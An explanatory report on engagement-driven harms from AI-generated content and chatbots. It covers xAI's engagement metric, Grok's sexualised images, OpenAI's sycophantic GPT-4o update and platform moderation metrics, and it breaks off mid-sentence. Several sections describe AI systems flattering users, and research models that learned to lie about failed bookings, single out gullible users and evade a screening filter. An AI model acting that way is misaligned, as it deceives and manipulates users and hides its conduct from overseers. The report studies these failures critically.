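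Some AI posts cause harm more directly. OECD's *AI-Generated Harmful Content Spreads Widely on TikTok* (2025) describes hundreds of accounts that used AI to spread sexualised content, including depictions of minors, and false claims about immigrants. It attributes 4.5 billion views in one month to these accounts' AI-generated posts, but gives no separate figure for the harmful ones. Finding and removing harmful posts is a task for moderation, because a payment rule aimed at repetitive videos could miss a hateful video that is original and well made.

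### New rules on payment and labels

YouTube updated its guidelines on 15 July 2025 to better identify "mass-produced and repetitious content". The rule targets mass production rather than AI itself, consistent with chief executive Neal Mohan's view that a video is no better or worse for being mostly AI-generated. Mohan later named "managing AI slop" as a priority for 2026. After the New York Times investigation, YouTube suspended five channels from its payment programme and removed some videos that broke its child-safety rules, according to Particle.news' *YouTube Penalizes Channels After NYT Finds Algorithm Flooding Kids’ Feeds*.

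No published evidence shows that the 2025 rule reduced the amount of slop. Kapwing found 21 per cent in its YouTube test about three months after the change, but had no earlier figure to compare it with. Five suspensions are also few compared with the 278 channels in its survey, though YouTube may have stopped paying others without announcing it. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 200 organisations and experts were still asking YouTube in April 2026 to act on AI videos for children.

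TikTok and Meta have concentrated on labels. TikTok requires users to label realistic AI content and may add labels itself, for example when a file carries metadata showing that AI made it. Net Influencer reports that TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos by November 2025. But in the two AI Forensics samples from June of that year, 58 per cent of AI videos on TikTok in one and 41 per cent in the other had no label or other disclosure. Creators had added all but one of the labels the researchers found.

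Meta requires users to label photorealistic video and realistic audio, but not still images, so people who post AI images of cabins and kitchens on Facebook would not have to label them. Meta may add a label if it detects AI. On Instagram, only 3 of the 13 AI posts in the sample had a label, and Instagram's website did not display the labels. Responding to DiResta and Goldstein in 2024, Meta said it had acted against pages engaged in inauthentic behaviour and had demoted the clickbait websites they linked to, which is closer to a change in incentives than labelling is.

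Labels may help viewers judge what they see without making slop less profitable. On TikTok, labelled and unlabelled AI videos did not differ significantly in engagement. Creators chose whether to label their videos, so this was not a controlled test, and deceptive videos might have lost viewers if TikTok had labelled them. But most viewers of a monkey video already know it is AI-generated, and if they keep watching despite a label, the owner still gets the views.

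## Chatbots and engagement targets at xAI and OpenAI

A chatbot can hold a person's attention more directly than a feed can, because it composes every reply for that person. xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok and owns X, instructed some of its chatbot characters to keep users talking. It later built an image editor into X, which people used to target others. OpenAI began rewarding ChatGPT for answers that users liked, and ChatGPT's answers became flattering.

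### Counting seconds at xAI

For much of 2025, Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among free iPhone apps. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from February 2026, report that Musk became a constant presence at xAI after leaving his government post in May 2025, and pressed staff to make Grok more popular. In repeated meetings he promoted a new metric, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent conversing with the chatbot. By this measure, someone who spends a lonely hour in repetitive conversation counts 180 times as much as someone who gets a correct answer in 20 seconds and leaves.

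Weeks after Musk's arrival, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. The Post obtained and verified source code from Grok's website that contained the companions' instructions. xAI told Ani to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be jealous and possessive. It told another character to ask a question or tell a random story if the conversation stalled.

A feed's ranker has to learn from data that quarrels bring replies, but at xAI somebody wrote the tactic into the companions' instructions in plain English, where any manager could have read it. The instructions are the best evidence that xAI wanted attention for its own sake, because they don't depend on anyone's memory. They don't show how well the tactic worked, and xAI has published no figures on whether the companions lengthened conversations.

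### Looser rules and ignored warnings

In the spring of 2025, xAI asked the staff who shape Grok's responses to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual, violent and otherwise disturbing content. The company had previously advised several teams to skip sexual material, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer it had dropped that advice, according to two people who spoke to the Post. An employee who worked on the image generator often saw requests for pictures of undressed people, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90 per cent of them.

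Two people also said that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. That team dealt with major harms such as cyberweapons, so its size only partly indicates how many people were monitoring the image tools. A small group of senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

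X's own safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and they struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. X's filters for child abuse material mostly looked for matches with known illegal images, so they would miss newly made ones. Users had also complained publicly, and one post on the subject in June drew more than 27 million views. In December 2025, xAI nevertheless merged its image-editing tools into X and opened them to anyone with an account.

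### Estimating the number of images

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the tool rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that Grok's account on X posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Many of the new images were sexualised pictures of real women, and some appeared to show children.

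The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, made separate estimates.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images posted by Grok | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
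| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

CCDH used AI to help classify its sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the group's table, which lists 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, including 101 in which the person appeared to be a child. Each sampled image represents about 231 posted images, which gives a total of roughly 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,300 that appeared to show children.

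Sampling error is small for the first figure but larger for the second, which is based on only 101 images. If the sample was classified correctly, the true number for the second was probably between about 19,000 and 28,000.

The definitions are a larger source of doubt. CCDH counted any image of a person in revealing clothing such as swimwear, so a picture like Musk's of himself would qualify. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* reports CCDH's caution that it did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented. The three million figure is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, not of victims. It also leaves out anything people made privately in Grok's app.

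Musk has long quarreled with CCDH, which he sued in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, and his appeal was pending in January 2026. The Times' lower figure doesn't depend on CCDH's work, and it is still very large. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material about real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because a video takes more work than a picture, but Grok had removed most of the work and gave users access to a large audience.

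### Growth in the same weeks

Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72 per cent higher between 1 and 19 January than in the same period in December, according to figures the Post reported from the market research firm Sensor Tower. Grok entered the top ten free iPhone apps. On 6 January Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced, without mentioning the images, that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history.

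The images probably caused some of the growth, but the outcry also gave X publicity, and other news in early January will have brought people to the site as well. Engagement also includes the protests. On 5 January one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" about a sexualised picture of herself, and if she wrote it as a reply, it counted towards the total like any other reply. Because the total includes such messages, the record does little to show whether X had become a better place to be.

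### Musk's answer and the regulators

Musk said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". This does not contradict CCDH, because its definition did not require nudity. He also said Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that if "adversarial hacking" of its prompts does something unexpected, the company fixes the bug immediately. Hacking is a poor explanation for millions of images that Grok posted publicly over more than a week. X said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

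On 8 January X restricted image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which cut the number of images considerably. Further technical restrictions followed on 14 January, according to The Independent. The Post found that US users of the Grok app could still make such pictures afterwards. According to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*, Reuters found in early February that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people, even after users warned that the subjects did not consent.

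Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans in January, but the main European regulators took much longer. The European Commission opened an investigation that month into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying the risks "seem to have materialised". A €120 million fine on X a few weeks earlier concerned other matters, such as its paid blue ticks.

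The Commission had still not ruled on the case when Vergnolle (2026) reviewed it on 3 December in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. X must publish an annual assessment of the risks its service poses, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports so far had mentioned Grok. One had classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk.

The British media regulator Ofcom announced on 14 October that it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had broken the law. It had not yet issued a provisional view. Its inquiry had already led X to close a gap that let accounts without age checks see pornography. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Ani and the other companions may no longer have sexually explicit conversations with users in the UK.

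The French case is criminal. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that in May the prosecutor asked investigating judges to place Musk, X and xAI under formal investigation, after Musk failed to appear for questioning in April.

Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue over the images, on 23 November. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* quotes Virginia's claim that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". xAI, which SpaceX bought in February and renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It also faces more than a dozen suits from individuals, and has sued at least two people it accuses of using Grok to make child abuse material.

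### A bad measure or a deliberate choice

The companions and the images need separate answers. The people Ani may have harmed are her users. If some of them regret the hours they spent with her, active seconds were a poor proxy for what they wanted, even though xAI got the active seconds it asked for.

The images harmed people who may never have opened Grok. Their distress is an externality that measures of Grok's use don't capture. A better measure of user satisfaction would not have helped, since the users who made the images presumably got what they wanted.

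It is harder to say whether xAI chose this outcome. It had loosened its own rules and received warnings, and Musk publicised the feature himself. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed guardrails or never built them for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. On market value, she links to a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. But X restricted the tool within about ten days, and xAI then advertised for more safety staff. A safety team of two or three people is about as consistent with neglect as with intent. The most defensible reading is that managers knew of the risk and accepted it, without necessarily expecting anything on this scale.

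The Post's account draws on more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, several people familiar with Musk's thinking, and documents. Some spoke anonymously because they feared professional retribution, and neither Musk nor the companies answered the Post's detailed questions. The reports of the new metric, the size of the safety team and the warnings at X each rest on two people, possibly the same two. Former employees can establish what they saw, such as a waiver, a meeting or an unanswered warning, but even someone who attended Musk's meetings can't know what he would have decided without the metric.

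The order of events gives some reason to doubt the metric's role. Staff received the waiver weeks before Musk left government, but according to the Post, he campaigned for active seconds after he left. xAI had therefore begun turning towards sexual content before the metric reportedly gained importance, and the desire for users may explain both. Time spent conversing with Grok also may not capture much of the value of a picture that Grok posts on X. In Facebook's case, an April 2020 memo linked a specific remedy to its effect on the engagement score, but no such document about Grok's image editor has become public.

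### OpenAI's flattering update

A much clearer case of proxy failure occurred at OpenAI in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

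In one stage of training, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with a weighted mixture of reward signals, and makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that score highly. The signals reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

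An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. A user asks ChatGPT about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal, and a flattering one scores 0.6. On users' ratings, the candid answer scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

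The flattering answer scores higher once the weight on ratings passes one third. If one team adds 0.2 to that weight and a second team separately tests a change with the same effect, neither would see any harm. Together the changes add 0.4, and the model learns to flatter. OpenAI's early assessment of the update was similar. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, including those to how the model used memory and fresher data.

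### Why the tests looked good

Before launch, OpenAI tested the model offline on mathematics, coding, general chat and personality. The results were generally good, but none of the tests that could decide a launch tracked sycophancy. Its safety tests dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and patterns of use. The update had begun to reward the model for thumbs-up ratings, so the model should get more of them in a test whether or not its advice has improved. The test was therefore a weak check on this fault. Facebook's early tests of its 2018 score had the same weakness.

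Only some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, noticed anything wrong. They said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on its numbers over these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In that first statement, part of which appears on OpenAI's forum, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully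 accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and the company withdrew a version that was doing well in its tests. Both facts suggest that it wanted something other than approval and had measured it badly. All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, however, which called the ratings only a likely cause of the shift. The company published neither the weights nor the A/B test results, so outsiders cannot check how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

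OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to block a launch over behavioural problems even when the A/B results look good. The second promise matters more because it would let testers stop a model for a fault that nobody can yet measure.

### Training on simulated approval

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had published a laboratory version of the problem, with much worse results, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. They had it talk to users simulated by other language models and collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from each. They then trained the model on these ratings and repeated the process with more users until the ratings stopped improving.

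The conversations covered four kinds of use, and in each the model found a harmful way to please:

- When users described a temptation such as drug use and wanted support for it, the model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, the model claimed that the booking had succeeded.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, the model left out the drawbacks.
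- When users asked about politics, the model agreed with their views, however extreme.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. The Gemma-2 family of models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed them too.

At first every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. For the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made most users sensible enough to reward good advice, leaving a small minority who were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when that minority was only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else good advice.

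A model can get more reward by treating users differently. If 98 out of 100 users approve of good advice and two approve of encouragement, a model gets 98 thumbs-up by giving everyone good advice, two by encouraging everyone, and 100 if it can tell the groups apart and give each what it approves of. An A/B test would show a small improvement in approval, and a reviewer who read 20 random conversations would have about a two in three chance of seeing nothing wrong.

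On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the harmful models often scored about the same as the original, and when 2 per cent of users were susceptible, there was no difference. Williams and colleagues also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This improved the benchmark scores but did little to change the models' behaviour, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data.

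The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the model's training data. This often reduced the harm. In the booking conversations, however, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and started talking users out of booking, which GPT-4o-mini was less likely to detect.

The experiments involved no real people, because the researchers considered it too costly and possibly unethical to expose people to such a model. They also invented the susceptible users, and they concede that one of their four set-ups was unrealistic. The experiments show what training can do if such users exist and reveal themselves, but not how many such people use ChatGPT or Grok. GPT-4o's general flattery in April 2025 fits the milder part of the pattern, but OpenAI's account contains no evidence that the model singled anyone out.

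Newer experiments have found similar harm, though not in every model. The AI prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained in 2026 also behaved differently depending on the listener, fabricating evidence more often before a sceptical juror than before a neutral one. Adding penalties to the reward considerably reduced their misconduct. Williams and colleagues had tried a similar approach, training the model to avoid answers that the screen had rejected, but this did not clearly work better than discarding those answers.

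In El and Zou's headline result from 2025, training Qwen for likes nearly tripled the share of its posts with unsupported numbers. The size and direction of that effect varied with the model and the simulated readers. Williams and colleagues found harm more consistently, but many of their simulated users gave a thumbs-up specifically for bad advice, whereas El and Zou's readers chose the post they preferred.

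## Automated moderation and its own metrics

Platforms also try to contain harmful posts through moderation, which means finding posts that break the rules and removing, labelling or demoting them. Software already does most of this work on Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, and Meta is now replacing many of its human reviewers with language models. Better software should catch more posts that break the rules, but it may do less about the posts that an engagement ranker favours, because many of those stay just within the rules.

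### From matching to human review

Large platforms usually check posts in stages, starting with the one that needs the least computing power. First, software reduces each upload to a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of material that moderators have already banned. Matching is fast and seldom wrong, but it finds only copies and close variants, so X's filters were poorly suited to the new images that Grok made.

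Classifiers, which are models trained on past moderation decisions, estimate the probability that a post breaks a given rule. The company sets the thresholds for acting on these estimates. It might automatically remove posts that score above 0.95 and send those between 0.6 and 0.95 for review. A lower threshold catches more violations but also more innocent posts.

During review, a language model can read a post alongside the written rule and account for irony or a caption that changes the meaning of a picture. People review the hardest cases. Language models are the newest part of Meta's moderation. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) notes that the company has used older kinds of AI against spam and abuse for years, alongside human moderators from contractors such as Accenture.

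AI-made posts are cheap to produce in large numbers, which strains all these stages. Suppose the software catches 99 per cent of hateful videos. Someone who uploads 20 different versions has an 18 per cent chance of getting at least one through, and someone who uploads 500 has a 99 per cent chance. The real odds are lower, because a platform can suspend an account after a few violations and the software tends to catch similar videos together. Still, a high catch rate per video may not stop someone who can keep uploading new versions.

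### Why posts crowd the line

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg published a note on how Facebook governed content. The company's research suggested that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it. The pattern seemed to hold wherever Facebook drew the line. Zuckerberg compared it to cable news and tabloids, and wrote that it could polarise the public and make Facebook's services worse. By that account, the pattern was at least partly a proxy failure, since higher engagement could come with worse services, which the company didn't want.

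A simple example shows why stricter rules don't remove the incentive. Suppose a post's severity s runs from 0 to 10, and every thousand people who see it produce 100 + 10s clicks, likes and comments. If the company removes everything at severity 8 or above, the most engaging posts left are those just under 8, with almost 180 per thousand viewers. If it moves the line to 6, the most engaging are those just under 6, with almost 160. The stricter rule removes the worst remaining posts, which may be worth a lot, but it also bans more speech and gives anyone chasing engagement a reason to post just under 6.

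Demotion works on the incentive directly. Packt, a technology publisher, reported in 2018 that Facebook planned to change its feed to demote borderline posts. In the example, a post of severity s earns no more than a bland one if the company multiplies the number of people who see it by

100 / (100 + 10s)

This means cutting the audience by 29 per cent at severity 4 and by 44 per cent just below severity 8. These cuts flatten the curve, and with larger cuts people get less attention for being provocative.

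Halving the ranking scores of probably harmful posts did not always work for Facebook, because posts with more engagement need a larger cut to offset it. Demotion also relies on a classifier's estimate of severity, which is itself a proxy. The estimate can be wrong, for example, when a joke about extremists looks much like an extremist's post.

*To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* makes a broader case for changing incentives. It argues that judging posts one by one cannot scale to a large platform without unacceptable bias, mistakes and controversy, while design changes such as added friction or weaker rewards for engagement don't require judging what people may say. Facebook made a change of this kind when it dropped some engagement signals for political and health content. Platforms still need to remove some material, such as videos of child abuse,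 because changing how it is ranked is not an adequate response.

### Ninety-nine per cent of what?

Companies report on their moderation with measures that can mislead much as engagement does. The best known is the *proactive rate*, the share of removed posts the company found before any user reported them. *Recall* is the share of all violating posts the company found. *Prevalence* is the share of views that go to violating posts.

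Suppose a platform has 1,000 violating posts and removes 300, of which its software found 297 and users reported 3. The proactive rate is 297/300, or 99 per cent. Recall is 300/1,000, or 30 per cent. The proactive rate excludes the other 700 posts, which are still up. The table shows what happens if the platform then handles user reports differently.

| Handling of user reports | Posts removed | Proactive rate | Recall |
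|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on 3 reports | 300 | 99% | 30% |
| Ignores every report | 297 | 100% | 29.7% |
| Acts on 203 reports | 500 | 59% | 50% |

The proactive rate is the share of posts a platform acts against that it found before any user reported them. The rate rises when the platform acts on fewer user reports, so a manager with a target for it would have a reason to neglect the people who report posts.

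The UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) includes figures from three companies on automated moderation. Meta told the committee that its automated systems removed 99 per cent of 8.2 million pieces of terrorist content before anyone reported them. TikTok gave an equivalent figure of 98.2 per cent for 140 million pieces of violating content. YouTube reported removing 8.6 million videos, roughly 96 per cent of them first detected by an automated classifier.

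Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines the proactive rate as a share of the content that the company acted on, not of all the content that broke its rules. Meta's rate for terrorist content would be 99 per cent whether the company had removed 95 per cent of all such content or only 30 per cent. In the first case, removing 8.2 million pieces would have left about 430,000 online. In the second, some 19 million would have remained.

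Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, complained to the committee that platforms "mark their own homework". Another witness, Abdul Rahman, said that X had acted against 1 million accounts for hateful material in 2021 but only 2,361 in 2024, a year with 66.9 million reports. X's representative thought the platform had become safer since Musk bought it. The number of sanctions does not show whether it has, because the number falls both when users behave better and when the company stops looking for violations. But a fall of more than 99 per cent is hard to explain by better behaviour.

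Recall is difficult to measure because it requires finding what the company missed. Prevalence is more practical because a company can sample views at random and have people check the posts. The result gives most weight to widely seen posts, and it is the only measure here that falls when demotion works. Facebook's first published figure for hate speech was 10 to 11 views per 10,000 in the third quarter of 2020, according to Culliford, a Reuters reporter. Deccan Herald gives 3 per 10,000 a year later, a drop that Meta credited to better technology and ranking changes.

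Prevalence has two weaknesses. The company decides what counts as a violation, so prevalence can change when the rules change, even if the feed stays the same. It is also an average, so it can hide heavy exposure among a few users. Suppose one Instagram user in 10,000 had a feed in which 93 per cent of views went to hate speech. If that user saw as many posts as everyone else, the feed would add less than 0.01 percentage points to prevalence, and Meta reports prevalence only to about that precision.

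### Meta's case for removing less

In January 2025 Zuckerberg said that Meta's moderation involved "too many mistakes and too much censorship". The company ended fact-checking in the United States, lifted restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender, and changed how it enforces its rules (Hendrix, 2025). Meta's automated systems now search mainly for illegal and severely harmful material, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud. For much of the rest, Meta waits for users to report a post.

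In a post quoted by Daring Fireball (2025), Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the company had been "over-enforcing" its rules and limiting legitimate political debate. He estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta removed millions of posts a day, so that rate would mean hundreds of thousands of mistaken removals daily. FIRE, a US free-speech organisation, welcomed the experiment and argued that narrow, well-defined rules reduce arbitrary enforcement.

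The committee reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions, called Meta's rule changes hasty and was concerned that the company had not said what human rights checks it had made beforehand. Leaked internal documents gave examples of posts that Meta would now allow, including crude descriptions of immigrants as filthy. Meta's representative told the committee that there should be space for some challenging conversations. Under the new rules, posts like those in the leaked documents no longer raise measured prevalence.

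*A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026), by the Nexus Project, a US group that studies antisemitism, states that Meta also stopped demoting posts its systems suspect of breaking the rules. Kaplan had promised only to end most of these demotions and to require more confidence for the rest. Either way, Meta weakened the tool that Zuckerberg had proposed in 2018 for flattening the curve.

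Meta then reported that its mistakes in the United States had fallen by half early in 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 per cent. Social Media Today objected that a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistakes.

An invented example shows why the objection matters. A platform has 1,000 violating posts and removes 600 of them, along with 200 innocent posts. After it raises its thresholds, it removes only 300 of 1,000 violating posts, along with 30 innocent ones. Mistaken removals have fallen by 85 per cent, and the share of removals that were correct, called *precision*, has risen from 75 to 91 per cent. But the number of violating posts still online has risen from 400 to 700. If the platform reported only mistaken removals, readers would see the improvement but not this increase.

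Meta's precision, the share of its removals that were correct, seems to have improved less than the headline of Particle's *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* suggests. The article is an automated news summary and so a weak source. It gives Meta's precision for the third quarter of 2025 as above 90 per cent on Facebook and above 87 per cent on Instagram. Roughly one removal in ten was still wrong, which is at the low end of Kaplan's estimate for 2024. Meta prefers to say that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of all content. Both figures can be right, because Meta removes less than 1 per cent of what people post.

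The trend did not continue smoothly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) described the company's rate of mistakes as consistent in the last quarter of 2025, except that the number of false positives (innocent posts treated as violations) more than doubled.

It is less clear whether users are seeing more violations. Social Media Today concluded that they were seeing more bullying because Meta's proactive detection of it had dropped by 20 per cent. But the proactive rate should fall when a company decides to wait for reports, even if users see no more bullying than before. Prevalence is the better guide, and Meta says it has stayed level for hateful conduct since 2025. Meta measures it against its looser rules, though, so posts that the old rules banned could have increased without affecting the figure.

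### Language models in place of reviewers

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. People would still decide the most serious cases, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models had already replaced about half of all requests for human review. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that this share is due to reach 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026.

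To support the change, Meta reports that in early trials the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. They also work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages. Across its rules generally, Meta says the models make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and find 10 per cent more violations.

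The general figures are much smaller than those for solicitation, and they are hard to interpret without a baseline. If human reviewers found 300 of 1,000 violating posts, finding 10 per cent more would raise recall from 30 to 33 per cent.

A lower average error rate can also hide a higher one for some users. Suppose human moderators make 10 mistakes per 100 decisions in every language. A model makes 8 per 100 in major languages, which account for nine-tenths of cases, and 15 per 100 in the rest. Its average is 8.7, or 13 per cent fewer mistakes, but speakers of the smaller languages face 50 per cent more.

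*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays a Guardian report in which employees said that the models miss nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly remove posts. "Skeleton teams" remained to correct the errors, some with half their former staff. These accounts are anonymous and come from people whose jobs are at risk, but who also see the models' mistakes.

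The group Repro Uncensored logged 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The rise may reflect more takedowns or more people who know where to report them. The count also doesn't show how many of the takedowns were wrong.

One result in Meta's prevalence figures favours the models. Meta reports that views of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 per cent at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Over the same period, views of violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram, which Meta attributes to world events. Both explanations may be correct, but they are also the ones a company would choose,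 and Meta has published no comparison that would test them.

Researchers who used language models as classifiers have reported accuracy more openly, though with small samples and older models. Measured against human labels, GPT-4o-mini had 62 per cent precision in flagging extremist or conspiratorial YouTube videos, and GPT-4o had 60 per cent recall for encouragement of harm in El and Zou's study. Neither model was tested on Meta's moderation task or under its rules, but the results are a reason to report precision and recall separately for each rule and language.

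Meta also plans to use AI to measure prevalence. This could make the measure less accurate if the auditing model misses the same posts as the moderating model. Suppose that posts using a new antisemitic code phrase would receive 1,000 views, and the moderating model prevents 700 of them by recognising and removing some of the posts. An auditing model that also fails to recognise the remaining posts would find nothing among the other 300 views and report a prevalence of zero. The Decoder reports that Meta's models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, so they may repeat some of the reviewers' errors. Meta would need people to check a random sample of views, including views of posts that both models classify as harmless.

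### What a new Instagram account can show

Outsiders cannot randomly sample what people view on Instagram, so they test it with their own accounts. For its November 2026 guide, the Nexus Project opened a new account, followed only Instagram's official account, searched for "synagogue" and watched a few of the videos Instagram offered. The first was an AI-made scene of Jews worshipping the Antichrist. The Christian Century's *Instagram is rife with antisemitic content, report says* reports that Instagram recommended 15 videos within an hour. Nexus judged 14 of them antisemitic, and nine of these came from verified accounts.

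Meta replied that the guide contained inaccuracies and that its protections against antisemitism were unchanged. Harrison Dupré checked the claim for the news site Futurism. In *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account* (2026), she describes searching for neutral terms such as "rabbi" and opening some hateful posts without liking or following anything. Hateful posts filled her home feed within 20 minutes.

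These tests show that Instagram's recommendations can go from a neutral search to a feed of hatred in under an hour. One account is enough to establish this serious finding, but the tests cannot show how often it happens to ordinary users. A new account has no friends or history, so the ranker relies almost entirely on what the tester watches, and both testers opened antisemitic posts. As in Kapwing's tests, the videos are also not independent of one another.

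A more passive test found a lower share. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Algorithmic Escalation* (2026) describes a test of two accounts, one for wellness and one for fitness. Each followed only mainstream creators and was used to watch videos for 45 minutes on each of three days in May. According to JNS's *Instagram algorithm steers users toward antisemitic content within days, watchdog says*, the group classed over 32 per cent of 59 videos and 24 per cent of 71 as antisemitic. These shares are still high for accounts that followed only wellness and fitness creators, but both organisations campaign against antisemitism and classified the videos themselves.

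Nexus blames Meta's 2025 changes, AI-made content and the recommendation system together. Its experiment cannot separate their effects, because nobody ran the same test in 2024. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did compare views before and after the changes, and JNS reports that views of racist and Nazi-themed merchandise from 11 accounts rose almost fourfold. This is weak evidence about the cause, because accounts that researchers notice for their popularity will usually have grown.

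In a stronger test, researchers would open several hundred accounts and randomly assign each one to search for "synagogue", "church" or "mosque". Software would play every video for the same length of time, and judges who don't know the search term would classify the results.

When Nexus researchers reported videos, Instagram quickly answered that the videos did not break its rules. The Anti-Defamation League had done the same on a larger scale early in 2026, reporting 150 accounts and 103 posts for links to white supremacists, terrorist organisations or sellers of Nazi merchandise. Jewish Insider (2026) reports that Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and 8 of the posts. The League chose the cases and may read the rules more strictly than Meta does. But Meta now relies on user reports to find much of the content it no longer looks for itself, and a removal rate of about 7.5 per cent suggests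 that reporting often fails.

### Community Notes and the writers who learn from ratings

For misleading posts, Meta's US replacement for fact-checkers is modelled on X's Community Notes. Volunteers propose a correction, other volunteers rate it, and it appears under the post if enough of them find it helpful. X told the Commons committee that a note must win approval from people who have tended to disagree in the past. Its published scoring method fits this model to the ratings:

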